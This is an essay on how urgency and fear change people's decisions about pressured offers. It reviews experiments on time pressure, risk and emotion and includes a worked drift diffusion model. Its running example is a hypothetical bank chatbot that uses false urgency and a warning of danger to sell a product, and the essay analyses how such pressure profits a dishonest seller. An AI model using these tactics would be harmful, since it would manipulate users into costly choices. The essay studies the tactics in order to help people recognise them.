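# Urgency and fear in AI persuasion: how pressure changes decisions about an offer

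## What a pressured offer is and how its effects are measured

A pressured offer is a proposal that comes with a reason to decide at once, usually a deadline, a warning of danger, or both. Examples include online shops' countdown timers, job offers that lapse on Friday, and fraudsters' phone calls about a compromised bank account. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of pressure for decades, mostly one element at a time. Chatbots built on large language models can now make such offers in conversation, answering each objection as it comes, with many people at once.

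For example, a bank's chatbot might tell a saver with $10,000 in an ordinary account that her account is at risk, and that she has 15 minutes to move the money into a "protected" product. The offer is the product itself, with its fees, interest and terms. The deadline is the 15 minutes, the threat is the danger to the account, and the persuader is the chatbot. The bank could change or remove any one of these without changing the others. It could sell the same product with no time limit, warn the saver and sell her nothing, or have a clerk write to her instead. An experimenter can therefore hold the product fixed, change only the time limit, and see whether more people buy.

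### Deadlines, time pressure and false urgency

A deadline is a stated limit on the time for deciding, and it may or may not produce time pressure, the feeling of having too little time. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello make the same distinction in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*. For example, fifteen minutes is plenty for a saver who already knows the product and wants it, but far too short for one who wants to read the terms and call her brother first.

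Feeling short of time can worsen decisions even when everyone has the same amount of time. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks make money over time and two lose it, and players have to discover which is which as they go. The researchers asked all the students to pick each card within two seconds. They told half the students that this was usually enough time to learn the task, and the other half that it usually was not. The score was the number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad ones. The first group averaged 22.49, or about 61 good cards in 100, and the second averaged 9.14, or about 55.

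That is a moderate difference, and scores within each group varied widely. Every group was told something about the time, so part of the gap could come from reassurance helping the people who received it. Telling people that they will probably fail may also discourage them as well as hurry them. The result is still good evidence that beliefs about time matter. DeDonno and Demaree also varied the real time per card, which made no significant difference, but they doubted that this part of the experiment had worked, so it is poor evidence that real limits don't matter.

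Urgency can be genuine. If thieves have the saver's password, she needs to act immediately, and a bank that waited a week to tell her would harm her. False urgency is a claim that one must decide quickly when nothing requires it. The saver can rarely tell from the message alone which she is facing, but an observer sometimes can by waiting for the time to run out. Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, did this with software that crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and then revisited sites of interest every four hours for five days. They counted a countdown timer as deceptive if the same offer stayed open after the timer reset or ran out. By that test, 157 of 393 timers (40%) were deceptive. They also found 88 messages saying that a sale would end soon without giving a date.

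This test catches only sellers who are bluffing. A bank that chose a 15-minute deadline for no particular reason would pass if it really did withdraw the product afterward, even though its customers had no time to look around. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) similarly distinguishes two problems with a fake timer. Buyers have too little information because they have no time for research, and they have false information because the decision was never urgent. An enforced deadline causes only the first problem.

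### Where the fear comes from

Psychologists call an emotion integral when it arises from the decision at hand, and incidental when it carries over from something else. The saver's worry that thieves will empty her account is integral to a choice about protecting it. If she is still shaken from a near miss on the road that morning, that fear is incidental and shouldn't affect where she keeps her savings, though it probably will. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, concludes that incidental emotions routinely affect unrelated decisions, typically without the person noticing. In an early experiment it describes, people who had read upsetting newspaper stories gave higher estimates of how many people die from various causes, whether or not the causes resembled the stories.

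Integral fear is often useful but can also mislead, so calling integral fear sound and incidental fear noise is too simple. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area that helps connect emotion to thought, keep choosing a risky option until they go bankrupt, even though they understand that it is a poor one. Skin measurements suggest that they lack the fear that would warn other people off. But integral fear also leads some people to drive because they are afraid to fly, although driving kills far more people over the same distance. The saver's fear is about as reliable as the warning that caused it. If nobody is after her money, the fear misleads her even though it is about the decision she is making.

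### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, draws on earlier philosophy to define rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion for AI systems. Rational persuasion influences listeners through facts and reasons they can examine, and it succeeds only if those reasons survive the examination. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion forcibly restricts what the person can choose.

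Coercion is the easiest of these to recognise, though threats can be hard to tell from offers. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. A threat is a proposal to make a person worse off unless she complies, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Which of the two a proposal is depends on the baseline used to judge whether she is worse or better off. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that this baseline could be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. Suppose the bank has always left ordinary accounts poorly guarded and now sells protection. This is an offer when measured against the bank's past conduct, but it looks more like a threat if the bank already owes every depositor a safe account.

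On the simplest reading, the chatbot's message is not coercive, because it warns about what thieves might do. "Move your money or we will close your account" would be different, because the sender would be threatening to cause the harm. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that even a bluffed threat to cause harm oneself is likely to be worse than a false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. In everyday use, "threat" covers both cases, but in research on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to escape it, the word means the danger described.

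The border between persuasion and manipulation is much less settled. One common approach treats manipulation as hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly follows it, describing manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. But nagging and guilt trips are as visible as a countdown clock on a screen, and most of us would call them manipulative.

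A true warning can work entirely through fear without being obviously manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of graphic pictures showing the effects of smoking or of texting while driving, which may tell viewers nothing new. A definition of manipulation that condemns every non-rational influence is therefore too broad. Widening "reason" to include emotion would still leave someone to decide which appeals to emotion are acceptable, which was the original question.

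The most useful answer for pressured offers comes from philosophers who regard manipulation as a kind of trickery. They hold that the manipulator tries to give the target a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the facts. It is then fair to frighten the saver about a real theft but manipulative to frighten her about an imaginary or trivial one. This account leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not deceive anyone. Other philosophers class those as pressure, somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that no clear boundary exists and that cases only resemble the standard examples to varying degrees.

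Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and many definitions depend on what the manipulator intends or believes, which is hard to establish for a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count manipulative cues, meaning identifiable moves in a message such as false urgency or an appeal to fear or guilt, and separately measure whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. They regard the attempt as a harm in itself, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, and the outcome as a harm if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. A limitation of counting cues is that an honest fraud alert may contain some of them too.

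### Two ways to be wrong

The saver can accept a bad offer or refuse a good one. Public discussion of scams understandably focuses on the first error, but which error is worse depends on the stakes.

Suppose the product, if genuine, would earn her $200 more than her present account, but she will lose the whole $10,000 if the message comes from a fraudster. If p is the probability that the offer is genuine, accepting is worthwhile on average only when 200p is greater than 10,000(1 − p), which requires p to be above 98%. Now suppose she is certain the message comes from her bank and is unsure only whether the danger is real. The product costs $50 and would fully protect her $10,000. The fee is worth paying if her chance of losing that money without it is greater than 0.5%.

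Both calculations are correct, but the first implies that a saver should be almost impossible to convince, and the second that they should buy on the slightest suspicion. A frightened saver is likely to do only the second.

If an experimenter reports only that a deadline raised the number of people who accepted an offer, readers cannot tell whether decisions got worse, because some of those people may have accepted a good offer. Similarly, a safeguard that led people to turn down everything would stop them from accepting bad offers, but it would also make them reject every good one. A fair test therefore needs both good and bad offers.

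### How studies measure the quality of a decision

Accuracy is the simplest measure, but it requires problems with a known right answer. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave statistical puzzles to 1,706 people. One puzzle describes Linda, a former student activist. Many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles designed to lead people into error do not represent many real situations.

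Financial choices seldom have one right answer, because people differ in how much risk they want. Experimenters therefore test whether people choose a dominated option, which leaves them worse off than another option whatever happens. If two funds hold identical shares and one charges a higher fee, choosing the higher-fee fund is a mistake however much risk the chooser wants. Studies of AI financial advice have used dominated funds for this reason. This method identifies a narrow class of errors clearly, but it can't be used to answer the harder question of whether a given protection is worth its cost to a saver.

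Researchers can test whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing which choice is right. They present the same choice in two forms and check whether the decision changes. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, although the figures are equivalent. Similarly, if the saver would buy the product with a clock on the screen but decline it without one, on identical terms and with ample time in both cases, the clock rather than the product's merits changed her decision. This test can't establish that a decision is right, because a person can be consistently wrong.

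Later regret comes closest to what people care about, but it depends on outcomes, which are partly luck. The saver might check everything, sensibly refuse, then lose the money to a thief the following week and regret a good decision. Measuring regret is also likely to miss many good offers that people turn down, since someone who refuses may never find out what she passed up.

Akbulut and colleagues record changes in belief or behaviour, which measure influence but by themselves show little about the quality of the decision. For example, a chatbot influences a saver whether it talks her into a bad product or out of one.

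### Fast and slow thinking

The usual explanation of why haste should harm decisions is dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. It distinguishes quick, effortless intuition (System 1) from deliberation, which takes time and effort (System 2). The intuitive answer comes first, and deliberation may correct it. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, while the right answer, five cents, supposedly takes reflection. On this account, a deadline harms decisions by leaving too little time for the correction.

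The main objection is that people often reach the right answer without having to correct an earlier one. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews experiments in which people first answer under a tight time limit, often while also memorising something, and then answer again with as much time as they like. People whose final answer was right had usually given it the first time. Limiting deliberation does lower accuracy, but in one of the largest studies, by Lawson and colleagues, accuracy fell only from 62% to 52%.

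Some critics want to drop the two types. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that lack of awareness, lack of intention, lack of control and mental efficiency occur together as the division implies. Defenders such as Evans and Stanovich, in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, reply that critics attack a generic theory that not all defenders hold. For pressured offers, how time pressure affects people in practice matters more than the labels. Lawson and colleagues found that people clearly did worse when hurried, but found only doubtful signs of a small benefit from slowing people below their natural pace.

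## What a deadline does to a decision

Hurried people make more mistakes. Evidence-accumulation models give a way to work out how many more, and how much a persuader gains from the hurry, which the distinction between fast and slow thinking does not. They describe a decision as a running tally of reasons for and against, which stops when one side is far enough ahead. The best known is the drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff and his colleagues developed for quick choices between two responses, such as whether a string of letters is a word.

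### A running tally of evidence

When the saver starts reading the chatbot's message about the "protected" product, her tally is at or near zero. The bank's logo moves it up a little, and a fee she hadn't expected moves it down. She accepts when the tally reaches an upper threshold and refuses when it reaches a lower one.

*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains what determines the result. The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which the tally moves. It is steep when the evidence is clear, and downward when the offer is bad. Noise makes the tally vary around that average, because the saver may happen to notice the attractive points first or briefly lose concentration, and sometimes the tally reaches the wrong threshold as a result. The distance between the thresholds is her response caution,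 meaning how much evidence she requires before answering. The tally can also start above zero, in which case she needs less evidence to accept than to refuse.

A deadline affects a decision because people can lower their response caution to finish in time. Participants told to favour speed over accuracy answer faster and make more errors, and Myers and colleagues treat caution as at least partly under conscious control. On this account, a hurried saver sees the same evidence as an unhurried one but needs less of it to decide.

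### A worked example

Put the threshold for accepting at +a and the threshold for refusing at −a. Call the starting point x and the drift rate v, and set the amount of noise to 1. The chance that she accepts is then

P(accept) = (1 − e^(−2v(x + a))) / (1 − e^(−4va))

This rearranges a standard result for the error rate, which appears in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016).

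Suppose a careful saver (a = 2) who leans neither way (x = 0) considers an offer that is bad but not obviously so (v = −0.5). The top of the fraction is 1 − e², or about −6.4, and the bottom is 1 − e⁴, or about −53.6, so she accepts 12% of the time, purely because of noise. If a deadline makes her halve her caution to a = 1, she accepts 27% of the time. Her average decision time also falls by about 70%, according to the formula that Srivastava and colleagues give.

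Suppose the chatbot opens with "your account is at risk", so that accepting seems sensible before the saver has read anything about the product. The model can represent this as a head start of x = 0.5. It raises the careful saver's chance of accepting from 12% to 21%, and the hurried saver's from 27% to 54%. The increase is about three times as large for the hurried saver because the head start takes her halfway to her threshold of 1, but takes the careful saver only a quarter of the way to her threshold of 2.

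The table adds a good offer with evidence of the same strength, v = +0.5.

| Chance of accepting | Careful (a = 2) | Hurried (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad offer, no head start | 12% | 27% |
| Bad offer, head start of 0.5 | 21% | 54% |
| Good offer, no head start | 88% | 73% |
| Good offer, head start of 0.5 | 94% | 90% |

When buyers hurry, the seller of a good product loses some sales because buyers reject more offers they should accept. The seller of a bad product gains from the hurry, and gains most when the message also gives buyers a head start toward accepting. In this model, an honest seller has no reason to hurry anyone who is already reading the offer. In practice, an honest seller might still set a deadline because some buyers put the message aside and never return to it.

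These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the head start stays the same size when caution falls. If it shrank in proportion, to 0.25, it would raise the hurried saver's chance of accepting the bad offer from 27% to 39%. That is 12 points, not much more than the 9 it adds for the careful saver. The second assumption is that framing works as a head start. It might instead bias how the saver reads everything that follows, which would change the drift rate. If it moved v from −0.5 to −0.25, the careful saver's chance of accepting would rise from 12% to 27%, and the hurried saver's from 27% to 38%. Haste would then make the framing slightly less effective, because the bias would have less time to build up.

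Experiments give some support to the head start. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, gave Chinese students a sum of money, such as 60 yuan, and had them choose between a gamble with a 25% chance of keeping all of it and a sure amount. The screen described the sure amount either as keeping 15 yuan or as losing 45. The two descriptions are equivalent, but people tend to take the sure amount when they read "keep" and to gamble when they read "lose". This difference was larger when the students had one second to decide than when they had no limit. Eye-tracking showed that the hurried students also looked at the options less often and for less time. The first of the two experiments had usable data from only 26 people, and one second is far less than any real offer allows. The result also fits the simpler explanation that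 hurried people read less and so rely more on the wording they do see.

A choice that reverses under time pressure is another clue that the decision began with a head start. Without a head start, lower caution moves the chance of accepting toward 50% but never past it. A head start makes it possible to cross 50%, as in the table, where the chance rises from 21% to 54%. *Stochastic representation decision theory* discusses an experiment in which the share of people choosing the less risky gamble rose from below half to above half as they had less time to decide. Decision field theory, an accumulation model for choices of this kind, can reproduce that reversal only with a head start, meaning an off-centre starting point. The paper's newer model reproduces it without one, so a reversal doesn't prove there was a head start.

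The percentages in the table illustrate a mechanism and are not sales forecasts. Researchers developed the model for well-trained people making quick choices, but the saver has 15 minutes to decide. The drift rate is also constant in the model, whereas a chatbot that answers each of her objections changes the evidence while she decides.

### Working faster, reading less and changing the rule

Settling for less evidence is one of several ways people cope with a short deadline. From the 1980s onward, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people adapt their methods of choosing to the time they have. According to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017), this line of research found that people under time pressure take in information faster, take in less of it, and compare options on a few features instead of evaluating each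 one as a whole. Moderate time limits may produce only the first of these changes. In one study by Payne and colleagues, described in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023), people under such limits worked faster without changing their method.

Suppose the saver is comparing three accounts, each with a fee, an interest rate and a rule about withdrawals. With an hour, she can consider whether a better rate makes up for a higher fee. Psychologists call this a compensatory strategy because a strength in one feature can offset a weakness in another. With two minutes, she might compare only the fees and pick the account with the lowest. This is a noncompensatory strategy because a good interest rate can't make up for a higher fee.

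The simpler rule can be better when time is short. If the saver starts a full comparison and runs out of time halfway, she may know everything about one account and nothing about the other two. If she compares only fees, she finishes. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann note that simple rules can outperform complex ones in environments that suit them. The fee rule would suit a market where accounts differ mainly in their fees.

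A persuader can make this habit fail by choosing what the hurried person sees first. If the chatbot opens with "no fee" and leaves the withdrawal penalty to the last paragraph, a saver who compares offers on the first feature she sees will choose badly, although the same habit might serve her well on a neutral comparison site. Gong and colleagues found that order mattered even with two options, with hurried students who read the "lose" wording gambling more when the sure option came second.

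It is harder to establish how many people change their rule, because researchers have to infer the rule from the choices. *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) reports an experiment in which 43 current and former students in Basel chose between pairs of gambles, with 30 seconds per choice in one half and two seconds in the other. Under pressure, the estimated share using a simpler kind of rule, comparing single outcomes one at a time instead of weighing up each gamble as a whole, rose from 4% to 23%. In a second experiment, with 60 students and limits averaging about four seconds, it rose from 21% to 38%, but this estimate was too uncertain to establish a change. The simple rule that best fitted the choices began by comparing the worst outcomes of the two gambles. Even with two seconds, most people still seemed to weigh up the whole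 gambles, but less reliably.

### Do hurried people take more risks?

Much of the research on time pressure concerns its effect on risk-taking. The saver can pay $50 for protection or keep a small chance of losing $10,000. A deadline will make the protection harder to sell if haste makes people more willing to gamble when they face a loss, and easier to sell if it makes them less willing. Good experiments support both possibilities.

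*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest set of experiments, four with about 1,700 people in total: 200 students in Sweden, 583 adults in the United States, and 320 and 606 students in Austria. Each question offered a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger one. A Swedish student might choose between winning 40 kronor for certain and an even chance of winning 100 or nothing. In the questions about losses, participants could lose the same amounts from money the researchers had given them. One question determined the actual payment. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to answer within seven seconds or to wait before answering, for seven seconds in Sweden and the United States and 20 in Austria.

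Across the four experiments, people with the seven-second limit gambled on losses 53.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those who had to wait. They gambled less on gains, 60.8% compared with 67.3%. The difference on losses appeared in every experiment, but the difference on gains was less consistent and did not appear in the last and largest one.

Both shifts cost money on average. In almost every question, the sure amount was no larger than the average result of the gamble, so gambling was usually the better choice for gains and the worse one for losses. People with the time limit moved away from the gamble for gains and toward it for losses.

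Comparing hurried people with people forced to wait cannot show which group changed, so it does not establish that haste makes people reckless about losses. Only the last experiment included a group that was neither hurried nor made to wait, and its results suggest a different conclusion. The table also includes a test in which people choose between two bowls of jellybeans. The larger bowl holds more winning beans but gives worse odds, so choosing it is an error.

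| Last Austrian experiment | Seven-second limit | No constraint | 20-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled on gains | 59.5% | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Gambled on losses | 45.3% | 45.4% | 39.5% |
| Chose the larger jellybean bowl | 33.8% | 28.2% | 18.3% |

On losses, only the group that had to wait behaved differently from the people who could take as long as they wanted; the hurried group did not. Waiting also clearly reduced the error in the jellybean task, while the increase under the time limit was small enough to be chance. These results offer more support for slowing people down than the doubtful benefit that Lawson and colleagues found, although 20 seconds in a laboratory is very different from a cooling-off period of several days.

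Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus fugit*, compared hurried people with unhurried ones and found that haste made people avoid risk when they faced losses. In the first of their two experiments, which they describe in a 2011 working paper, 176 students in Amsterdam had either four seconds or a minute for each choice. In some questions the sure amount equalled the average of the gamble, such as losing €10 for certain or taking an even chance of losing €20. On losses, the hurried students took the safe option 60.1% of the time and the unhurried ones 46.7%. On gains, both groups took it a little over 70% of the time.

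The time limits probably explain part of the disagreement. With a minute available, the Amsterdam students typically took about six seconds, so a four-second limit forced most of them to speed up. Kirchler's questions were simpler, and a seven-second limit may have rushed hardly anyone, which would explain why that group matched the group without a limit on losses. Kirchler and colleagues say the Amsterdam study's smaller samples, more complex questions and shorter limit could all have added error.

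Kocher and colleagues also gave people choices that mixed gains with losses, which come closest to a pressured offer. In one question, the first option was certain to lose either €11 or €14. The second had a 15% chance of winning €8 and an 85% chance of losing €17, making it both worse on average and riskier. In three questions of this kind, students with time to think chose the option with the possible win 28% of the time, and hurried students chose it 47% of the time. When the screen showed the average result of each option, students with time to think chose it only 10% of the time, but hurried students still chose it 41% of the time.

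Hurried students were also more likely to avoid an option with a single noticeable loss, even when it was better on average. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people short of time focus on their overall chance of at least breaking even, and less on how much they could win or lose. A seller could exploit this by describing a poor product as the only way to avoid any loss. But the hurried students also reported more stress, so the lack of time may not explain the whole change.

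A smaller experiment was consistent with Kocher's result on losses. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) gave each of 40 students a time limit based on that student's speed in practice. The students gambled on losses 32% of the time under pressure and 38% without it. Lin and Jia found the opposite tendency in a game where 38 students bet a small or a large sum, with an even chance of winning or losing it. The students chose the large bet more often when they had one second than when they had two or three.

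*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers with 65,574 respondents. The effects split 61.5% to 38.5%, but published accounts differ on which direction was the majority. Most effects show less risk taking under time pressure according to the paper's abstract, but more according to a summary on the site Consumer Researcher. Either way, a general claim that haste makes people reckless, or timid, would be wrong for a large share of the studies.

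In the meta-analysis, time pressure leads to less risk taking when the options are framed as losses than when they are framed as gains, which agrees with Kocher. It also leads to less risk taking when people read a description of the odds than when they learn them by trial and error. Someone who receives an unfamiliar offer to avoid a loss is facing a loss and has only a description of the odds. This gives some reason to expect a deadline to help sell protection, but a comparison between groups of studies is weaker evidence than an experiment that tests the question directly.

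### More mistakes or a different taste for risk?

Part of the confusion about time pressure comes from treating every change in choices as a change in what people want. Suppose that people with plenty of time choose the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time. If haste only makes their choices more erratic, that figure will move toward 50%, and they will seem bolder. If they had started at 60%, the same change would make them seem more timid. Studies with different starting points could therefore report opposite effects of time pressure when haste only caused more mistakes. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, describes the same problem in research on intelligence, where random choices look like a taste for risk in most tasks that measure risk taking.

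Olschewski and Rieskamp designed their experiments to separate the effect of time pressure on people's attitudes to risk from its effect on how consistently people follow those attitudes. They fitted a model that estimated the two separately for each person. Under pressure, consistency fell for almost everyone, while attitudes to risk showed no systematic change, even though participants chose the riskier gamble slightly more often (40% of the time when they had two seconds, compared with 36% when they had 30). The second experiment gave the same result, as did three different ways of modelling the errors.

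The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was dominated, meaning that the other offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. People chose the dominated gamble more often under time pressure. Their rate rose from 3.3% with 30 seconds to 9.7% under pressure when it was the riskier of the two, and from 16.8% to 22.5% when it was the safer. This is the clearest evidence here that time pressure makes decisions worse, not just different. The increase was about six percentage points in both cases, under limits so short that each person had decided that quickly in only a quarter of the practice choices.

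Kirchler and colleagues also found that people's choices were noisier under time pressure. Someone who prefers a sure €4 to a gamble should also prefer a sure €5 to it. Between 17% and 29% of people with the seven-second limit broke this kind of rule, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait. After allowing for the noise, the researchers still found a difference in attitudes to risk, though the evidence was stronger for losses than for gains. In the last experiment, the hurried group's choices on gains were also noisier than the unconstrained group's, so the limit had some effect even though it didn't change how much people gambled on losses.

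Random error would push choices toward an even split, so it cannot easily explain why safe choices on losses rose from just under half to well over half in Kocher's study. Nor does it explain why Wegier and Spaniol's students moved further from half. The most reasonable reading is that haste reliably makes choices more erratic and, under tight time limits, may also make people more cautious about losses. The evidence for erratic choices is stronger, since researchers find them whichever way the average moves.

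The slowest people can also drop out of the results. For instance, Kocher and colleagues excluded students who missed the time limit on any question used for a given measure. If the people who run out of time are also the ones who cope worst, the remaining data make time pressure look less harmful than it is. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2019) found in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* that overlooking this problem would give a very different assessment of how people perform under pressure. In a market, the slowest customers still count in the outcome, because they either buy before they finish reading or miss the offer.

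Missing the time limit also has different consequences in the laboratory. In Kocher's experiment, a student who failed to answer received the worst result that either option could produce. In Kirchler's, a student who failed to answer a question about losses could lose the whole fee for turning up. A saver who lets the 15 minutes run out keeps the account she has. The laboratory results apply to her most directly if she believes the threat, because then she too expects to lose something by doing nothing.

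### When a quick decision is as good as a slow one

Haste does little harm when the evidence is strong. If the offer is so plainly bad that the drift rate is −2 instead of −0.5, then with no head start the hurried saver accepts it 1.8% of the time, and the careful one almost never does. Haste also does little harm when the evidence is very weak. With a drift rate of −0.1, the hurried saver accepts 45% of the time and the careful one 40%, although the careful one spends about four times as long deciding. Haste does the most harm when an offer is bad but it takes some thought to see that, so a dishonest seller would want to make offers of this kind.

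The weak case also shows why time matters outside the laboratory. Rereading a vague message for an hour would barely help the saver, but calling the bank on a number she already has might settle the matter in a minute, because it gives her much stronger evidence. Participants in these experiments had nothing to look up and nobody to call, so the experiments measure only how haste affects thinking. A 15-minute deadline that prevents the call could do more harm than the few points of added error in the experiments suggest.

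Familiarity should help as well. In a second experiment, Wegier and Spaniol let people learn about the gambles by sampling their results instead of reading the odds, and found no effect of time pressure on risk taking. The groups had only 24 and 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result is consistent with De Neys's finding that people who end up with the right answer to a puzzle have usually had it from the start. A saver who has bought similar products for years may lose nothing by deciding in a minute. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues found that cognitive ability also predicts how well people decide under time pressure and whether they keep to their usual strategy.

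### Whether the deadline has to be real

If a person believes an invented deadline, it should affect her decision in the same way as a real one, because she sets her response caution and chooses what to read according to how much time she thinks she has. Whether the offer would really lapse makes a difference only after the deadline, when she has already decided.

Indirect evidence supports this. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite DeDonno and Demaree's card-game experiment and two other studies as showing that people change their behaviour when they perceive time pressure that does not exist. These studies varied what people believed about the time, but did not directly compare a false deadline with a true one of the same length. The wording may matter too. Belli and colleagues found that ambiguous time constraints led to less risk taking than objective ones, so "hurry, this won't last" may not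 have quite the same effect as a clock showing 15 minutes.

An invented deadline gives the seller more freedom than a real one. Real deadlines often depend on something outside the seller's control, such as the end of a tax year or the departure of a flight, and may leave the buyer plenty of time. A seller who invents a deadline can give customers enough time to accept and too little to check the offer. But an invented deadline works only on people who believe it. A customer who has watched a countdown reach zero and start again has good reason to take her time over the next one.

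## What fear does to a decision

A deadline limits what the saver can find out before she decides, while a warning changes what she expects to happen if she does nothing. Once she is frightened, she may overestimate how likely the danger is, take in less of the offer, and want to buy just to stop feeling afraid.

The evidence that frightened people take in less comes mostly from experiments on acute stress, a brief bodily response. Fear usually causes it, but researchers can also produce it with cold water or a difficult test. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of looking at a problem). The saver needs both to weigh a fee against an interest rate. In *Effects of Stress on Economic Decision-Making* (2014), stress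 did not change how people aged 50 and over felt about risk, but it substantially reduced the effort they put into learning about financial decisions. A frightened buyer may therefore read very little even when she has plenty of time.

The wish for relief helps a seller whether or not the product works, because buying can end the worry at once. A saver who refuses goes on worrying, even if refusing is right, and may never learn that nobody was after her money. The size of this effect is hard to measure because someone who pays to feel better and someone who overestimates the danger make the same choice.

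### Fear, anger and the size of the danger

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, proposed that unpleasant emotions differ in how they affect decisions, because each comes with its own judgements about the world. An older view was that they all make people more pessimistic about whatever they are judging. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. People carry these judgements over to whatever they consider next, so frightened people should see more danger than angry ones. Han, Lerner and Keltner, in *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, later applied the idea to what people buy.

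Lerner and Keltner reported four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Fearful people gave more pessimistic estimates and made safer choices, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were more like those of happy people than those of fearful people. In the first study, 75 students chose between a certain result and a gamble when comparing programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. In the second, 601 students estimated their own chances, compared with other people's, of events such as having a heart attack before 50 or marrying someone wealthy. The third, with 118 people, compared events that were clearly controllable or uncontrollable with more ambiguous ones. The first three studies measured how fearful or angry people generally were, and the fourth induced the emotions.

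After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and other researchers studied fear and anger in 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This was true whether people already felt the emotion or the researchers induced it. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people did.

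*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans online. More fearful people were again more pessimistic, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). But fearfulness did not predict whether people preferred the certain programme or the gamble (correlation −0.03). The original finding on choices came from only 75 students, and Lu and colleagues note that some of the 2001 results narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

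The findings on anger are less certain. Angrier people in the replication were slightly more pessimistic overall (−0.15), and anger was associated with optimism only after the researchers controlled for fear and happiness. Even then, angrier people were more pessimistic about bad events, the kind a warning describes. So there is little reason to expect an angry saver to dismiss the danger, though she may well refuse to deal with whoever sent the message.

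Lu and colleagues measured people's usual emotions without inducing fear. Some people may be both fearful and pessimistic because they face more danger, so the correlation cannot show what a warning would do. Experiments that induce emotions can show this, but their results conflict. The September 11 study supports the account, but in the last of three studies in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, inducing fear rather than anger made no difference to people's estimates of risk or to their choices. The evidence that fear raises estimates of danger is fairly good, and better than the evidence that it makes people dislike gambling.

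The effect of fear may also depend on whether the risk comes from chance or from another person. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, induced fear or anger and then had people bet either on lotteries or on what another person would do. Frightened people were more cautious than angry ones about the lotteries but less cautious about betting on a person. The saver faces both kinds of risk, since she has to judge whether thieves will strike and whether the sender of the message is honest. Fear could make her more worried about the thieves than an angry customer would be, but also more willing to trust the chatbot.

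### Paying $600 to avoid losing $1,000

Suppose the chatbot offers to protect the saver completely against a $1,000 loss for a fee of $600. Doing nothing costs her, on average, $1,000 times the probability of the loss, so the fee is fair only if the loss is at least 60% likely.

If the real danger is 5%, doing nothing costs her $50 on average, and the $600 fee is twelve times that. But if the warning convinces her that the danger is 80%, she expects doing nothing to cost $800. Paying the fee then seems to save her $200, so she pays it and ends up $550 worse off on average.

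Her arithmetic is correct, and her attitude to risk may not have changed. The mistake is in the 80% figure, so checking her sums would not reveal it, but asking her where the figure came from might.

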